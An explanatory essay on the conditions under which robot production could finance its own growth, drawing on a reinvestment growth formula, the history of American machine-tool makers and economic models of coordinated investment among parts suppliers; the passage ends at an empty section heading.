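# When robot production could sustain its own growth: parts suppliers, scale effects and industrial take-off

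## What it means for robot production to reproduce itself

An industrial robot is a programmable machine that handles parts or tools, most often a jointed arm fixed to a factory floor. *How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026) estimates that manufacturers built about 570,000 robot arms in 2025, mostly for electronics and car plants, and about 16,000 humanoids, which have a roughly human body. Some of those arms already help to make other robots, but the work still depends on human builders, technicians and assemblers. If robots could take over that work too, a growing stock of robots could build more robots each year. Could that growth sustain itself, and under what conditions?

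In the past, machines needed people to run them, so a country that doubled its lathes without doubling its machinists got much less than twice the output. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) attributes the lack of explosive growth in the stock of machines to this limit, and argues that AI-controlled robots able to replace almost all skilled labour would remove it. The economists Philip Trammell and Anton Korinek reach a similar result: fully automating production would raise the growth rate dramatically, even if people still did all the research. A lasting jump in the growth rate of physical output would be an industrial take-off. But both arguments assume robots can already do nearly everything. Whether a robot industry could grow to that point on its own earnings depends on costs, suppliers and materials.

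### Copying a machine and paying for the next one

*The Industrial Explosion* (2025), a note from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the effects of advanced AI, describes a set of factories that can reproduce only as a whole, and treats a single robot that builds a copy of itself as unlikely. Each factory in the set makes parts for machines that make parts for other machines. NASA's *Replicating systems concepts* (1982) proposed the same idea for the Moon, with a factory able to construct duplicates of itself.

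Engineers measure this kind of physical copying by closure: the share of what a production system needs, by mass, value or number of parts, that the system makes itself. *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004) offers the factories of the United States, taken together, as proof that full closure is possible, at least with people running the machines. Smaller systems fall short of this. The space manufacturing studies reviewed in the book arrived at 90–96% closure, with the other 4–10% brought in from outside. Engineers call these imports "vitamin parts", and they tend to be light and hard to make, such as microelectronics, ball bearings and precision instruments. A high percentage by mass can therefore be misleading. *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth* (Turyshev, 2026) keeps separate accounts for each class of equipment in a space settlement because extra structural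 metal cannot replace a missing sensor.

Robot production reproduces itself economically when the earnings of existing robots pay for the next ones, even if the firm buys every gear from outside. Edhan and Hellman (2026), in *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy*, call the economy-wide version "breakaway", the point at which savings out of machine income cover both the upkeep and the further expansion of the automated system without workers' savings. Closure and financial independence can arrive in either order, because in their model breakaway can come while people still do part of the work, and an almost fully automated economy may still need workers' savings to pay for its next machines.

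Growth depends on the economic test, so robot production here counts as self-reproducing if it grows by reinvesting its own output or earnings, without continued outside finance or a growing human workforce. Outside money may well start this growth. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* predicts that if returns were high, investors would invest heavily and the number of robots would rise faster than robot earnings alone would allow, until the market saturated.

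A fast rise in robot numbers is therefore weak evidence of self-reproduction. Humanoid output doubled about every six months between 2022 and 2025, but Denain and Rivière found that most buyers wanted the machines for research or marketing, so the earnings of earlier humanoids did not pay for later ones. *When will androids outnumber humans?* (Zaccone, Tunstall and Ausubel, 2026) fits a curve that climbs from 10,000 humanoids in 2025 to a billion in 2050, with both endpoints taken from other people's forecasts. None of the robots on that curve come from robot-run production, and human investors, factories and customers could bring the total to a billion without any self-reproduction.

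### The chain behind a robot

A robot reaches its user through several layers of firms. Mines and mills supply steel, copper and magnets. Parts suppliers turn these into components, robot makers design and assemble the machine, and users put it to work in a warehouse, a car plant or, sometimes, a parts supplier's own workshop. Orders and money flow from users back towards the mines and mills.

Four kinds of component matter most in what follows. An electric motor spins fast but with little turning force. A reducer is a precision gearbox that converts this spin into the slow, strong movement of a joint, and Denain and Rivière count 20 to 40 of them in a humanoid. A precision screw converts rotation into a straight push. Sensors measure the position of a joint and the force on it so that the controller can correct the movement.

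A robot can help produce more robots by making parts, such as gears, or by earning money, for example by stacking shelves, that its owner can spend on another robot. That order can be filled only if every layer of suppliers can deliver. Todd, in *How quickly could robots scale up?*, calculated that the world's car industry handles enough material for about a billion robots a year and might convert within five years. A reader replied that the final factory is rarely the bottleneck. A large car plant depends on surrounding firms for motors, pumps, seats and gauges, and it stops when one of them fails to deliver. Todd had partly allowed for this by naming sensors as a possible shortage, but an estimate based on tonnes of metal cannot reveal such shortages.

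### Three conditions

For robot production to sustain its own growth, three things have to hold together:

1. A robot must earn more than it costs, after upkeep and wear.

2. Parts suppliers must expand as orders grow, without price rises that cancel the robot's surplus.

3. Inputs that robots cannot make must not run short.

A robot has to earn back more than its purchase price. *Models Matter* (2026), a study of robot arms that learn to handle objects by touch and force, puts the price of an arm with its gripper and controller at $30,000. Mounting hardware, safety documentation, tooling, cabling and a reserve for unexpected costs bring the total for a working system to about $60,000. Electricity adds only about $800 over the robot's life.

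Durability counts for much more. In *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, the journalist Timothy Lee and Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the AI evaluation group METR, debate when machines could keep themselves going without people. Lee recalls pavement delivery robots that seemed ready to spread everywhere six years earlier but have not, probably because of repairs, human attendants and thin margins. He argues that a humanoid whose elbow motor fails after a week will never pay for itself, however clever its software. Cotra thinks poor control holds today's robots back more than poor bodies do. If so, better AI would raise the earnings of existing hardware. Both may be right, since a robot needs both durable hardware and good control to meet the earnings condition.

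Supply can fall short even when each robot looks profitable at today's prices. Binder (2026), in *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion*, expects a robot boom to begin with rising prices, as investors outbid one another for machinery and construction workers. High prices give suppliers a reason to build new plants. But a supplier that doubts the boom will last may prefer to charge more for the same output, and then the money meant for additional robots goes to more expensive parts.

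The inputs that robots cannot make include ores, land, energy sources and any human work that machines cannot yet do. Lee's example is a mine in Chile where robots do 99% of the work. A person still has to be at that mine to do the remaining 1%, and an economy contains many such places. Such an input can limit how fast production grows even when it is a tiny part of total cost.

### The growth formula

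A short formula shows how these conditions interact. Suppose a fleet of N robots. Each robot brings in r dollars a year after electricity, repairs and other running costs, its owners reinvest a share s of that, and a new robot costs c. The fleet then pays for sN(r/c) new robots a year. If a fraction d of the fleet wears out each year, the yearly growth rate is

g = s(r/c) − d

and the doubling time, the time in which the fleet doubles, is ln 2 divided by g, or roughly 0.69/g.

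Take a robot that costs $50,000, earns $20,000 a year and lasts five years, so that a fifth of the fleet wears out annually. With all earnings reinvested, g is 0.4 − 0.2, or 20% a year, and the fleet doubles in about 3.5 years. The payback time, in which a machine earns its own cost, is only 2.5 years. The fleet takes longer to double than a robot takes to pay for itself because half of the earnings go on replacing worn-out machines. These are illustrative figures, and small changes to them matter a great deal:

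| Case | Change from the example | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting example | none | 20% | 3.5 years |
| Owners take out half the earnings | s = 0.5 | 0% | never |
| Dearer parts double the robot's cost | c = $100,000 | 0% | never |
| Competition halves earnings | r = $10,000 | 0% | never |
| Robots last three years | d = 0.33 | 7% | about 10 years |
| Robots become 20% cheaper | c = $40,000 | 30% | 2.3 years |

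Robot production sustains its own growth only if each robot earns enough to buy more than one successor before it wears out. The robot in the starting example earns $100,000 over its life, twice its cost. If its owner spends half of that on something else, the rest buys only one replacement and growth stops, even though the robot is profitable. Zaccone and colleagues reach the same condition from population biology: robot-made production amplifies itself only if the yearly output of new robots per robot exceeds the yearly retirement rate.

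Different assumptions about wear and delivery time can change the growth rate without moving this threshold, the point at which growth stops. The formula treats wear as a constant fraction of the fleet. If every robot instead worked perfectly for exactly five years and then stopped, the example would give about 32% a year, because a growing fleet consists mostly of young machines. A one-year wait between order and delivery would lower the original 20% to about 15%. Wear also matters when no money is involved. In Turyshev's settlement model, a supply of 3,000 tonnes of equipment a year reaches the target stock in 9 years if nothing wears out and in about 13 years with retirement included, while a supply of 1,000 tonnes a year never reaches it.

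Published estimates of earnings are far higher than those in the example. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* describes a hypothetical $100,000 humanoid that works nearly all hours, does the work of five people on $50,000 a year, and pays for itself in under six months. Binder's illustration is a $30,000 robot that replaces $30-an-hour labour around the clock and pays for itself in six weeks. Both cases assume that a robot matches a person hour for hour, though their arithmetic is correct. *Models Matter* estimates that a single arm running 24 hours a day does about 75% of what a person does in one eight-hour shift. If it also ran at weekends, it would replace about one full-time worker rather than five. Most of the gap between the optimistic payback times and present experience is therefore due to r, the work a robot gets done, and better control software could close much of it without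 changing the hardware.

Earnings per robot will also change as the fleet grows. The first robots go to the jobs that pay best, later ones take what is left, and competition among robots offering the same service lowers its price. Zaccone and colleagues model both falling and rising productivity. If the productivity of each robot falls as the stock grows, a fleet that starts above the threshold expands for a while and then levels off at a fixed size. If productivity rises with the stock, a fleet that starts below the threshold must exceed a critical size for its growth to speed up; if it is smaller, robots retire faster than they are replaced and the fleet shrinks. Nobody yet has the production data to tell which case applies.

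### Why robots might get cheaper as output grows

The case for rising productivity rests on three effects that are easily confused. The first is economies of scale, a fall in cost per unit as one firm produces more. A mould that costs $100,000 adds $100 to each part in a run of 1,000 and $1 to each part in a run of 100,000. *Modular Mechanism Design Optimization in Large-Scale Systems with Manufacturing Cost Considerations* (2025) describes how mass production is more expensive than making pieces singly at low volumes, becomes cheaper beyond a break-even volume, and ends up near the cost of the material. For a parts supplier, the break-even volume is the critical size, the level of orders above which a large, specialised plant covers its fixed cost.

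External economies are savings that a firm gets from the growth of its whole industry. The English economist Alfred Marshall, in *Principles of Economics* (1890), observed that once an industry settles in a district, "subsidiary trades" grow up nearby to supply it with tools and materials. Bellandi (2003), in *Some Remarks on Marshallian External Economies and Industrial Tendencies*, explains that Marshall distinguished these savings from internal economies, which come from a firm's own resources and management. A small robot maker may get cheap reducers because its rivals' orders keep a big reducer plant busy. A firm that orders early helps to create the cheap supply, but its competitors share the benefit, so each firm has some reason to wait for the others.

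The learning curve is the regular fall in unit cost with each doubling of cumulative production, the total made so far. The idea goes back to Wright's 1936 study of aircraft. If cost falls 20% per doubling, a common figure for industry, the cost after n doublings is 0.8ⁿ of the original. Ten doublings would cut it to about 11%, bringing a $50,000 robot down to roughly $5,400. But ten doublings also require about a thousand times the original cumulative output, so an industry that had made 100,000 humanoids would have to reach 100 million. The rate is also uncertain. Todd reports estimates from 5% to 40% in various industries. After ten doublings, the cost would be 60% of the original at the lowest rate and less than 1% at the highest.

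In the growth formula, the learning curve lowers c while competition lowers r. If each doubling takes 20% off the cost, growth speeds up as long as earnings per robot fall by less than 20% over the same doubling. That would create a feedback loop in which more robots lead to cheaper robots, which lead to more robots.

The experience curve, which relates falling costs to cumulative production, can help sustain the growth of robot production only if production causes the fall in cost. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, tested the curve on 51 products and technologies and found that its forecasts worked reasonably well. Assuming that costs fall by a steady percentage each year worked about equally well, because cumulative production usually grows at a steady percentage too. It is therefore hard to separate the effect of learning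 from the effects of research, plant size or cheaper inputs. Lower prices may also cause higher production by bringing in more orders. If robots get cheaper mainly because laboratories improve them over time, extra production will lower costs by less than the curve implies.

A robot's parts also get cheaper at different rates. Forethought warns that, in its own forecasts, one type of equipment that improves slowly and has no good substitute could hold back the growth of everything else. Suppose that reducers and screws made up half the cost of a robot and never got cheaper, while the other half got 20% cheaper with each doubling of production. After ten doublings, the robot would still cost 55% of the original amount, compared with 11% if all its parts had got cheaper at the 20% rate.

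## American machine-tool makers in the nineteenth century

A gear gets cheaper once some firm finds it worthwhile to build special gear-making equipment. The history of machine tools shows how such firms come about, and is the oldest large case of machines helping to make machines. A machine tool is a power-driven machine that cuts metal. A lathe spins metal against a cutting edge to make round parts, while a milling machine feeds metal past a rotating toothed cutter to make flat or shaped ones. Lathes and milling machines consist largely of such parts, so a workshop with a few machine tools and skilled machinists can make most of another machine tool. American firms used almost no machine tools in 1820 and about a million in 1930 (Thomson 2010, *Understanding Machine Tool Development in the United States*).

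### From sideline to separate industry

The first users built their own equipment. *The Division of Labor is Limited by the Extent of the Market* (Stigler 1951) recounts that each cotton mill set up a machine shop to build and repair its machines. Gun makers also developed many of the tools they needed. Until about 1840, independent machine shops made a wide range of products for nearby customers, because heavy machinery was expensive to move. *Technological Change in the Machine Tool Industry, 1840–1910* (Rosenberg 1963) links their later specialisation to the railways, which cut freight costs and let a shop sell a narrower range over a wider area. British visitors reported in 1854 that some American works still made both locomotives and spinning machinery, partly because demand was "not always sufficient to occupy large works in a single manufacture".

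Joseph Brown of Providence, Rhode Island, tried to specialise in machine tools in the 1830s, but found too few buyers and made clocks instead. His firm, Brown & Sharpe, later became one of the country's leading toolmakers. McDougall (1966), in *Machine Tool Output, 1861–1910*, found from the company's accounts that it still earned more from sewing machines than from machine tools until 1885, and that machine tools first exceeded half of its sales in 1898. McDougall therefore dates a distinct machine-tool industry to about 1900. Robertson (1966), in *Changing Production of Metalworking Machinery, 1860–1920*, dates it to 1880, by which time the toolmakers had a trade magazine that listed them as a separate branch. Robertson adds that many Cincinnati firms of the late nineteenth century would buy one lathe or planer from a good maker and then build copies for themselves, so machine tools were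 also being made in customers' workshops, where no census counted them.

Patents show more clearly how toolmaking separated from tool use. Thomson examined 773 American patents for metalworking lathes and, where possible, identified whether the firm behind each one sold machine tools or only used them. Toolmakers received 26% of the traceable patents from 1846 to 1865, 46% around 1870–81 and 69% around 1910–21. Lathe invention had shifted from users to specialists, although firms such as General Electric and Singer kept designing lathes for their own factories.

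### The same operations in guns, bicycles and cars

Specialist toolmakers could find enough work because very different products needed the same operations. Rosenberg called this technological convergence. Rifle makers and sewing-machine makers both had to turn, drill, mill and grind metal accurately. A toolmaker that solved a problem for one industry could sell the solution to the next, and several modest markets together could support a specialist. Bresnahan (2019), in *Technological change in ICT*, emphasises a second benefit in Rosenberg's account, a pool of knowledge that a competitive supplier industry builds up and its customers can draw on.

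The milling machine originated in gun making, and by 1880 milling machines made up 25–30% of the machines in some gun factories. During the Civil War Frederick Howe, who ran a rifle works in Providence, noticed that workers were still making twist drills by hand and asked Brown to mechanise the job. Brown responded with the universal milling machine, first shipped in 1862, which could do so many other jobs that toolrooms in every metalworking industry had a use for it.

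The turret lathe holds several cutting tools on a revolving head, so it can perform a series of operations on a part without anyone changing the tool. Howe had worked on it at a Vermont gun factory and wanted Brown to build some for the rifle works. Brown improved the design and also used the lathes to make sewing machines. Toolmakers later adapted turret lathes to make bicycle wheel hubs, and locomotive builders then used those lathes to make crankpins. Factories also changed products. Albert Pope had the first Columbia bicycles built in a corner of a sewing-machine plant in 1878, and many firms that made only bicycles in 1900 were mainly making cars by 1905.

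McDougall sorted Brown & Sharpe's shipments by the buyer's industry, which makes these shifts visible:

| Machines shipped to | 1861–64 | 1870–74 | 1880–84 | 1890–94 | 1895–99 | 1900–04 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sewing- and shoe-machine makers | 22 | 135 | 120 | 93 | 140 | 253 |
| Bicycle makers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 32 | 267 | 78 |
| Car makers | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 55 | 268 |
| Other toolmakers | 16 | 16 | 63 | 194 | 439 | 649 |
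| All buyers, including unidentified ones | 201 | 507 | 1,010 | 2,529 | 6,506 | 9,305 |

When bicycle makers cut their orders after 1900, orders from car makers more than made up for the loss. A toolmaker that could serve only bicycle factories would have lost most of its business. For the same reason, a gear plant with customers outside robotics is more likely to stay busy while robot orders are still small.

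### When a process is worth a firm of its own

Adam Smith argued in 1776 that the size of the market limits the division of labour. Stigler repeats Smith's example of Scottish Highlanders, who would be more productive if each family did not have to bake and brew for itself. They have to because a few scattered families cannot keep a full-time baker busy.

The American economist Allyn Young added in *Increasing Returns and Economic Progress* (1928) that specialisation can itself enlarge the market. He observed that it would be wasteful to make a hammer to drive a single nail, or to fill a factory with special tools to build a hundred cars. When sales are larger, the special tools pay for themselves and cars get cheaper. Car makers can then offer more cars in exchange for other goods, which enlarges the market for those goods and makes special tools worthwhile there too. Young wrote that "the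 division of labour depends in large part upon the division of labour". Sandilands (2000) reads this as a claim that growth is itself a major source of growth.

Young's loop works only if demand is elastic, meaning that when a good becomes cheaper and more plentiful, buyers offer more of their own goods for it in total. The loop is also slow, because people have to learn new trades, capital takes time to accumulate, and some natural resources are scarce. The next improvement may also be so expensive that nobody can make it until the expected gains have grown large enough. Young thought that even an all-knowing industrial dictator could speed up the process only somewhat.

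Stigler asked when an individual firm would hand a process to a specialist. He began by treating the firm as a series of processes, such as casting, toolmaking, assembly and selling, each with its own cost curve. As output rises, the unit cost falls for some processes and rises for others. The firm's average cost is the sum of these unit costs.

In an invented example, a sewing-machine maker's tool shop costs $10,000 a year plus $1 for every sewing machine. All its other work costs $40 per sewing machine at an output of 1,000 a year and $60 at 2,000, because a bigger factory is harder to manage. At 1,000, the tool shop adds $11 per sewing machine, for a total of $51. At 2,000, it adds only $6, but the total rises to $66. The firm therefore stays small and keeps an underused tool shop. This answers an old objection to Smith, that if larger output always lowered costs, one firm would take over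 each industry.

A specialist could run one tool shop for several sewing-machine makers. Suppose selling and delivery add $3 per sewing machine to its costs. With one customer making 1,000 sewing machines a year, the specialist's cost is $14 per sewing machine, so the customer's own shop is cheaper. The cost falls to $9 with two such customers and $5 with ten. The specialist becomes viable once its customers together make more than about 1,430 sewing machines a year, the critical size in this example.

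The first specialist has a monopoly, but it cannot charge more than $11, which is what its customers would spend to do the work themselves. If the industry continues to grow, other specialists enter, competition pushes the price towards $5, and some of the newcomers may hand over some of their own processes to other specialists. The sequence reverses when an industry shrinks. When the cotton market declined in the 1920s, textile-machinery firms that had once dropped their sidelines began making paper machinery, oil burners and refrigerators.

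The $11 price limit matters to robot makers because they need their suppliers' savings to reach them. It protects customers only as long as they could reopen their own shops, and a firm that has sold its equipment and lost its toolmakers may not be able to. Stigler reports a related point made earlier by the economist Frank Knight, that savings external to one industry may be internal to its supplier, where they favour monopoly. The supplier may then keep those savings.

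### How well the theory fits

Stigler predicted that growing industries would split into specialists and declining ones would recombine. The available figures gave this some support, but Stigler did not consider them conclusive. The share of American manufacturing companies owning plants that supplied one another fell from 13% of about 4,600 companies in 1919 to 10% of about 5,600 in 1937. But companies with several plants probably grew in importance, so integrated firms may still have increased their share of output. The lathe patents fit the prediction better, though they cover only one kind of machine.

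Later models support the argument under certain conditions. Elberfeld (2002), in *Market size and vertical integration*, confirms it for competitive markets with free entry, but finds an exception when entry into the parts market is restricted. De Fontenay and Hogendorn (2005), in *Entry and Vertical Disintegration*, show that coordination failures can prevent firms from separating even when separation would be efficient. A specialist may wait for customers to close their tool shops while the customers wait for a reliable specialist. A similar coordination problem underlies Rosenstein-Rodan's model of coordinated investment.

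The giant corporations that produced many of their own inputs seem to contradict Stigler, but *The vanishing hand* (Langlois 2003) treats them as a temporary episode in a much longer process of specialisation. Specialisation did not guarantee progress, however. In 1860 Birmingham was the world's leading centre of small-arms production, and separate workshops there made the barrels, locks and triggers and fitted the sights. American machine methods later transformed the trade, and Stigler suspects that Birmingham's scattered workshops allowed too little technical experimentation.

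### Why machine tools did not multiply without limit

Robertson estimates that American output of metalworking machinery rose from about $1 million in 1860 to $2.5 million in 1870, $7.5 million in 1880 and $32 million in 1890. Output thus doubled every six years on average, and most of the growth in the 1880s was real, since prices changed little. A depression then cut output to about $11 million in 1894, and by 1900 it had recovered only to $25 million. Over the forty years, output grew by an average of about 8% a year, a doubling time of almost nine years. The early figures are rough because Robertson had to infer the national total from a few firms in Philadelphia.

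The machines could probably have multiplied faster. In 1929, according to Thomson, the toolmakers' 47,000 workers produced about 49,000 lathes, milling machines and grinding machines, along with other equipment. If each worker used two machines, which is only a guess, the industry made the equivalent of half its own equipment in a year. If toolmakers had kept all of this output and found people to run it, their capacity could have doubled in about two years.

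American machine-tool makers sold nearly all of their output rather than keeping it. Of the Brown & Sharpe machines whose buyers McDougall could identify, only about 11% went to other toolmakers. The rest went to makers of guns, cash registers, electrical equipment and other goods, so demand for machine tools depended on sales of those goods. Money was less of an obstacle. Between 1895 and 1904 Brown & Sharpe paid out only about a fifth of its recorded profits as dividends, which suggests that it could finance much of its growth itself, although its accounts were crude.

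Skilled labour was a more serious limit. Specialist toolmakers employed about 1,000 people in 1860 and 29,000 in 1900, by Thomson's count. The workforce grew about thirtyfold while the value of output grew about twenty-five-fold. The two series do not cover exactly the same firms, but there is no sign that toolmakers were learning to grow without more workers. Better machines did save labour on particular jobs: one grinding machine finished a car's crankshaft in 15 minutes instead of five hours. But each machine still needed trained workers to set it up and run it. Brown & Sharpe trained many machinists and often complained that other firms hired them away. Of 106 prominent employees whom Thomson traced, almost 70% left, many to start or run toolmaking firms, which hurt the company but helped the industry. Such growth was not self-reproducing by the definition used for robots, because it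 depended on an ever larger human workforce.

Robots that could do a machinist's job would remove this limit, but they would not create customers. In the slump of the 1890s, output fell by two-thirds because orders fell, even though the plants and trained workers were still there. An earlier slump had cut Brown & Sharpe's shipments from 133 machines in 1873 to 31 in 1875. Wartime governments could prevent such collapses by guaranteeing orders, but only for a few years.

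Durable equipment made the swings worse. About 300,000 lathes were in use in 1930, and production in 1929 was only 8% of that number. For milling machines the figure was 5%. Low wear helps a fleet expand in the growth formula, but it also means that customers who already have enough machines order very few. Suppose a factory has 100 lathes that last 20 years each, so that it replaces five a year. If its sales rise by 10%, it needs ten more and orders 15. If sales then stay at the new level, its orders fall back to about five. The toolmaker loses two-thirds of its orders even though its customer's sales have not fallen, and any plant it built for the boom stands mostly idle. Toolmakers that had lived through a few such cycles had good reason to let customers wait longer in the next boom rather than build a new factory.

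## Rosenstein-Rodan's shoe factory and the model of coordinated investment

A toolmaker that expects a slump will not build a new plant, even if its customers could keep the plant busy by expanding at the same time. Paul Rosenstein-Rodan, an economist at University College London, analysed this kind of hesitation for a whole region. In *Problems of Industrialisation of Eastern and South-Eastern Europe* (1943), he looked for industrial jobs for 20–25 million people who had little or no work on the land. Alacevich (2019) notes that economists often treat the article as the founding work of development economics.

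Suppose 20,000 of these people go to work in a large shoe factory. They earn much more than before, and if they spent all their wages on shoes, they would buy 90% of the output, with profit accounting for the other 10%. But they also want food, clothes and furniture, so the factory has to find other buyers for most of its shoes. Now suppose a million people go to work in many industries that make what workers buy. Workers in each industry buy what the others make, so each factory runs a much smaller risk of being unable to sell its output. The factories don't need new technology for this, but they have to start together.

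Rosenstein-Rodan wanted to plan the region's new industry "like one huge firm or trust". Creditor countries and the region itself would each own half, and governments would guarantee a 3% dividend on the shares their countries bought. Rosenstein-Rodan thought this guarantee would cost them nothing, because the trust as a whole was much less risky than the separate firms within it. A power station, for example, might lose money while creating profits for makers of electrical equipment, and a trust that owned both would collect those profits. Industry alone would need £4.8 billion over ten years, in a region with a yearly income of £2 billion.

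Two of Rosenstein-Rodan's assumptions do not carry over to robots. He assumed that the technology already existed elsewhere and that poor workers' purchases were easy to predict. Demand for humanoids is harder to predict. Robots also receive no wages and buy no goods, so his argument applies to them only if factories can benefit one another in some way other than through their workers' spending.

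### Why the simplest version fails

*Industrialization and the Big Push* (Murphy, Shleifer and Vishny, 1989) turns the story into a mathematical model. In the model, households spend the same amount on each of many goods, and each of the L workers earns a wage of 1. Anyone can make any good by hand, at one unit per worker. In each industry, one firm can also set up a factory, which takes F workers. Each production worker in the factory then makes α units, where α is greater than 1.

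Competition from handicraft producers keeps the price at 1. A factory's production cost is 1/α per unit, so it earns a = 1 − 1/α on each unit it sells. If total income is y, households spend y on each good, and the factory's profit is

ay − F.

Income consists of wages and profits. If a share n of industries have factories, then

y = (L − nF)/(1 − na).

The top of the fraction is the number of workers left for production after setting up the factories. Dividing by 1 − na adds the extra income from their higher productivity.

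Suppose there are 100 workers, a factory doubles output per worker, and setting one up takes 60 workers. The first factory sells 100 units and earns 50 before paying for its set-up, which leaves it with a loss of 10. Its owners have less to spend, so the next factory faces a slightly smaller market. If every industry built a factory, 60 workers would be busy with set-up and the other 40 would make 80 units of each good, fewer than the 100 they could all make by hand. Each factory would then lose 20, so coordinating the investment would make the losses worse.

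If the set-up cost were 40 workers instead, the first factory would gain 10 and the others would follow without any plan. Either way, the model has only one equilibrium, an outcome in which no firm would gain by changing its decision given what the others do. Each additional factory changes total income by its own profit times a multiplier, so a loss-making factory shrinks the market for everyone else.

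The shoe factory seemed to avoid this problem because its workers had been idle or underemployed, so most of their wages were new spending. In the simplest model, the same people would have earned the same wage making goods by hand, so a factory adds to demand only through its profit. Coordination matters only if a factory helps other factories even when it loses money.

### Three additions that produce two outcomes

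Murphy and colleagues' first addition is a wage premium that persuades people to work in factories. Their second is a time lag, so firms invest in one period and sell in the next. The table shows both, again with 100 workers and factories that double output per worker. The numbers are illustrative, and the last case assumes a zero interest rate.

| Version | Workers needed for set-up | Profit of a lone factory | Profit of each factory if all build |
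|---|---|---|---|
| Simplest model | 60 | −10 | −20 |
| Factory wages 50% higher | 20 | −5 | +10 |
| Build first, sell later | 60 | −10 | +40 |

If a lone factory pays its workers a premium over what they would otherwise earn, they spend most of it on other firms' goods. If all industries build factories, the workers spend their higher wages on one another's products and every factory makes a profit.

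When investment takes place over time, construction uses 60 workers in the first period, but all 100 can produce in the second. Together they make 200 units of each good, and each factory earns 100 after spending 60. Even if a lone factory loses money overall, it still brings in cash in the second period, when the other factories need customers.

During construction, however, people must accept a much lower income, 40 instead of 100 in this example. Unless they are happy to wait, the interest rate has to rise to persuade them. At an interest rate above 67% between the two periods, the factories would lose money even if all of them were built. A robot boom in which many firms borrowed at once would face the same limit.

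The third addition is shared infrastructure, such as a railway. Most of a railway's costs are fixed, so each factory that uses it helps to pay for a service that the others need too. Suppose every factory in the build-first example needs the railway, which costs the equivalent of 30 workers per industry. Half the factories take 55 workers to set up and half take 75. If all of them build, they have the equivalent of 45 or 25 workers left to pay for transport. The average is 35, which is more than the 30 needed, so the railway is worth building.

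But if the railway company cannot tell the two kinds of factory apart, it must charge them the same price. It can charge at most 25 without driving half of them away, so it cannot cover its cost of 30. Even a railway that could cover its cost may not be built if its owners fear that the factories will not appear. Murphy and colleagues add that one large customer can solve this problem, as coffee growers did for Colombia's railways in the 1880s.

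The wage premium matters little for a fully automated factory. If robot earnings reach other industries only through the profits of robot owners, consumer demand works as in the simplest model, and a robot factory that loses money does not increase other firms' sales. Investment over time and shared suppliers still matter, because a robot factory buys parts and helps pay for its suppliers' plants whether or not it makes a profit.

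### Reducers, robots and critical size

A large reducer plant resembles the railway. Suppose a robot contains 10 reducers, and a new plant could make them more cheaply than existing workshops. The plant costs $40 million a year and earns $200 on each reducer after materials and other running costs. Its critical size is therefore 200,000 reducers a year, enough for 20,000 robots. If robot makers build only 5,000 robots a year, the plant loses $30 million a year. At 50,000 robots, it makes a profit of $60 million.

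A robot maker is considering a plant for 50,000 robots a year, which would cost $250 million annually. With old reducers it would earn $4,000 per robot before paying for the plant, and with new ones $6,000. These figures are also invented, but they show how two profitable plants can fail to appear:

| | No new reducer plant | New reducer plant |
|---|---|---|
| No new robot plant | Neither firm gains or loses | Reducer maker loses $30m a year |
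| New robot plant | Robot maker loses $50m a year | Reducer maker gains $60m and robot maker gains $50m a year |

Both firms build if each expects the other to, and together they gain $110 million a year, but neither builds if each expects the other to stay out. In Stigler's account of specialisation, a specialist appears once the market is large enough, whereas here the market reaches that size only if the specialist appears.

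A reducer maker that cares only about its average profit will build if it thinks the chance of a new robot plant is above one in three. The robot maker needs at least a one-in-two chance that the reducer plant will be built, because it has as much to lose as to gain.

The problem gets worse as the number of missing suppliers grows. Suppose the robot maker needs new reducers, screws, motors, sensors and bearings to earn $6,000 per robot, and earns only $4,000 if any of them is missing. If each supplier has an 80% chance of building its plant, independently of the others, the chance that all five build is only 33%. The robot maker would stay out even though each supplier would probably build.

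### When a larger market brings more kinds of parts

Several economists have modelled this dependence between suppliers and their customers for whole economies. Okuno-Fujiwara (1991), in *Industrial Policy in Japan*, describes a 1988 model in which an industry can either remain at zero output because its costs are too high or produce at a large scale with low costs. Both outcomes are possible when a few firms dominate a critical stage of production, such as the supply of parts. The savings in this model come from competition, because new suppliers all make the same part and their entry lowers the margin each can charge (Ciccone and Matsuyama, 1996, *Start-up costs and pecuniary externalities as barriers to economic development*).

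A larger market can also support more types of part. In Ciccone and Matsuyama's model, a given quantity of inputs becomes more productive when it is spread over more specialised types. Productivity rises in proportion to n^(1/(σ − 1)), where n is the number of types and σ measures how easily one type can replace another. If σ is 5, doubling the number of types makes the same quantity of inputs about 19% more productive. A robot maker might benefit in this way by buying a reducer designed for a wrist instead of adapting one designed for a shoulder.

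A new supplier takes some customers from existing ones, but it also widens the choice of parts, which encourages producers to use more bought parts and less direct labour. Suppose 100 suppliers share 10% of an industry's spending, or 0.1% each. If the number of suppliers doubles and their total share rises to 15%, each gets only 0.075%. If their total share rises to 30%, each gets 0.15%, so the newcomers have made the older firms better off. Only this stronger response can create a trap, in which few suppliers enter because there are few already.

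Optimism is sometimes enough to escape the trap. If start-up costs are low and the economy is close to the threshold, suppliers that expect many others to enter will enter too, and their expectations come true. But starting a firm takes workers away from production. Ciccone and Matsuyama found that when productivity is low, this often makes entry unprofitable even if everyone enters together. Coordinated investment can also fail in Murphy and colleagues' model, when the fixed costs of building everywhere exceed the gains.

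An economy that escapes the trap becomes richer but may still stop growing. Suppliers' combined share of spending cannot exceed 100%, so as their number increases, each one's sales eventually fall until nobody else wants to enter. In Ciccone and Matsuyama's model, growth continues only if starting a new supplier gets cheaper as more are founded, for example because engineers learn from earlier products. For robot production, a coordinated round of investment could therefore bring a large one-off increase in output without making growth self-sustaining.

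In *The division of labor and economic development*, Rodríguez-Clare (1996) examined a small country that trades finished goods at world prices. It can export a simple good that needs few specialised inputs or a complex one that needs many. Firms don't make the complex good because the inputs are missing, and suppliers don't make the inputs because they would have no customers. Wages and returns on capital can both be lower than they would be if the country made the complex good, so foreign investors have no particular reason to bring money in.

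Under the model's main assumptions, two stable outcomes exist only at intermediate levels of capital. Whatever people expect, a country with very little capital makes the simple good and a country with a lot of capital makes the complex one. Similarly, if existing robot makers came to need reducers for more than 20,000 robots a year, the reducer plant would be profitable without any promise from the new robot maker. So if demand keeps rising for other reasons, a coordination problem may delay growth for some years but not prevent it.

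### Contracts, common owners and patient investors

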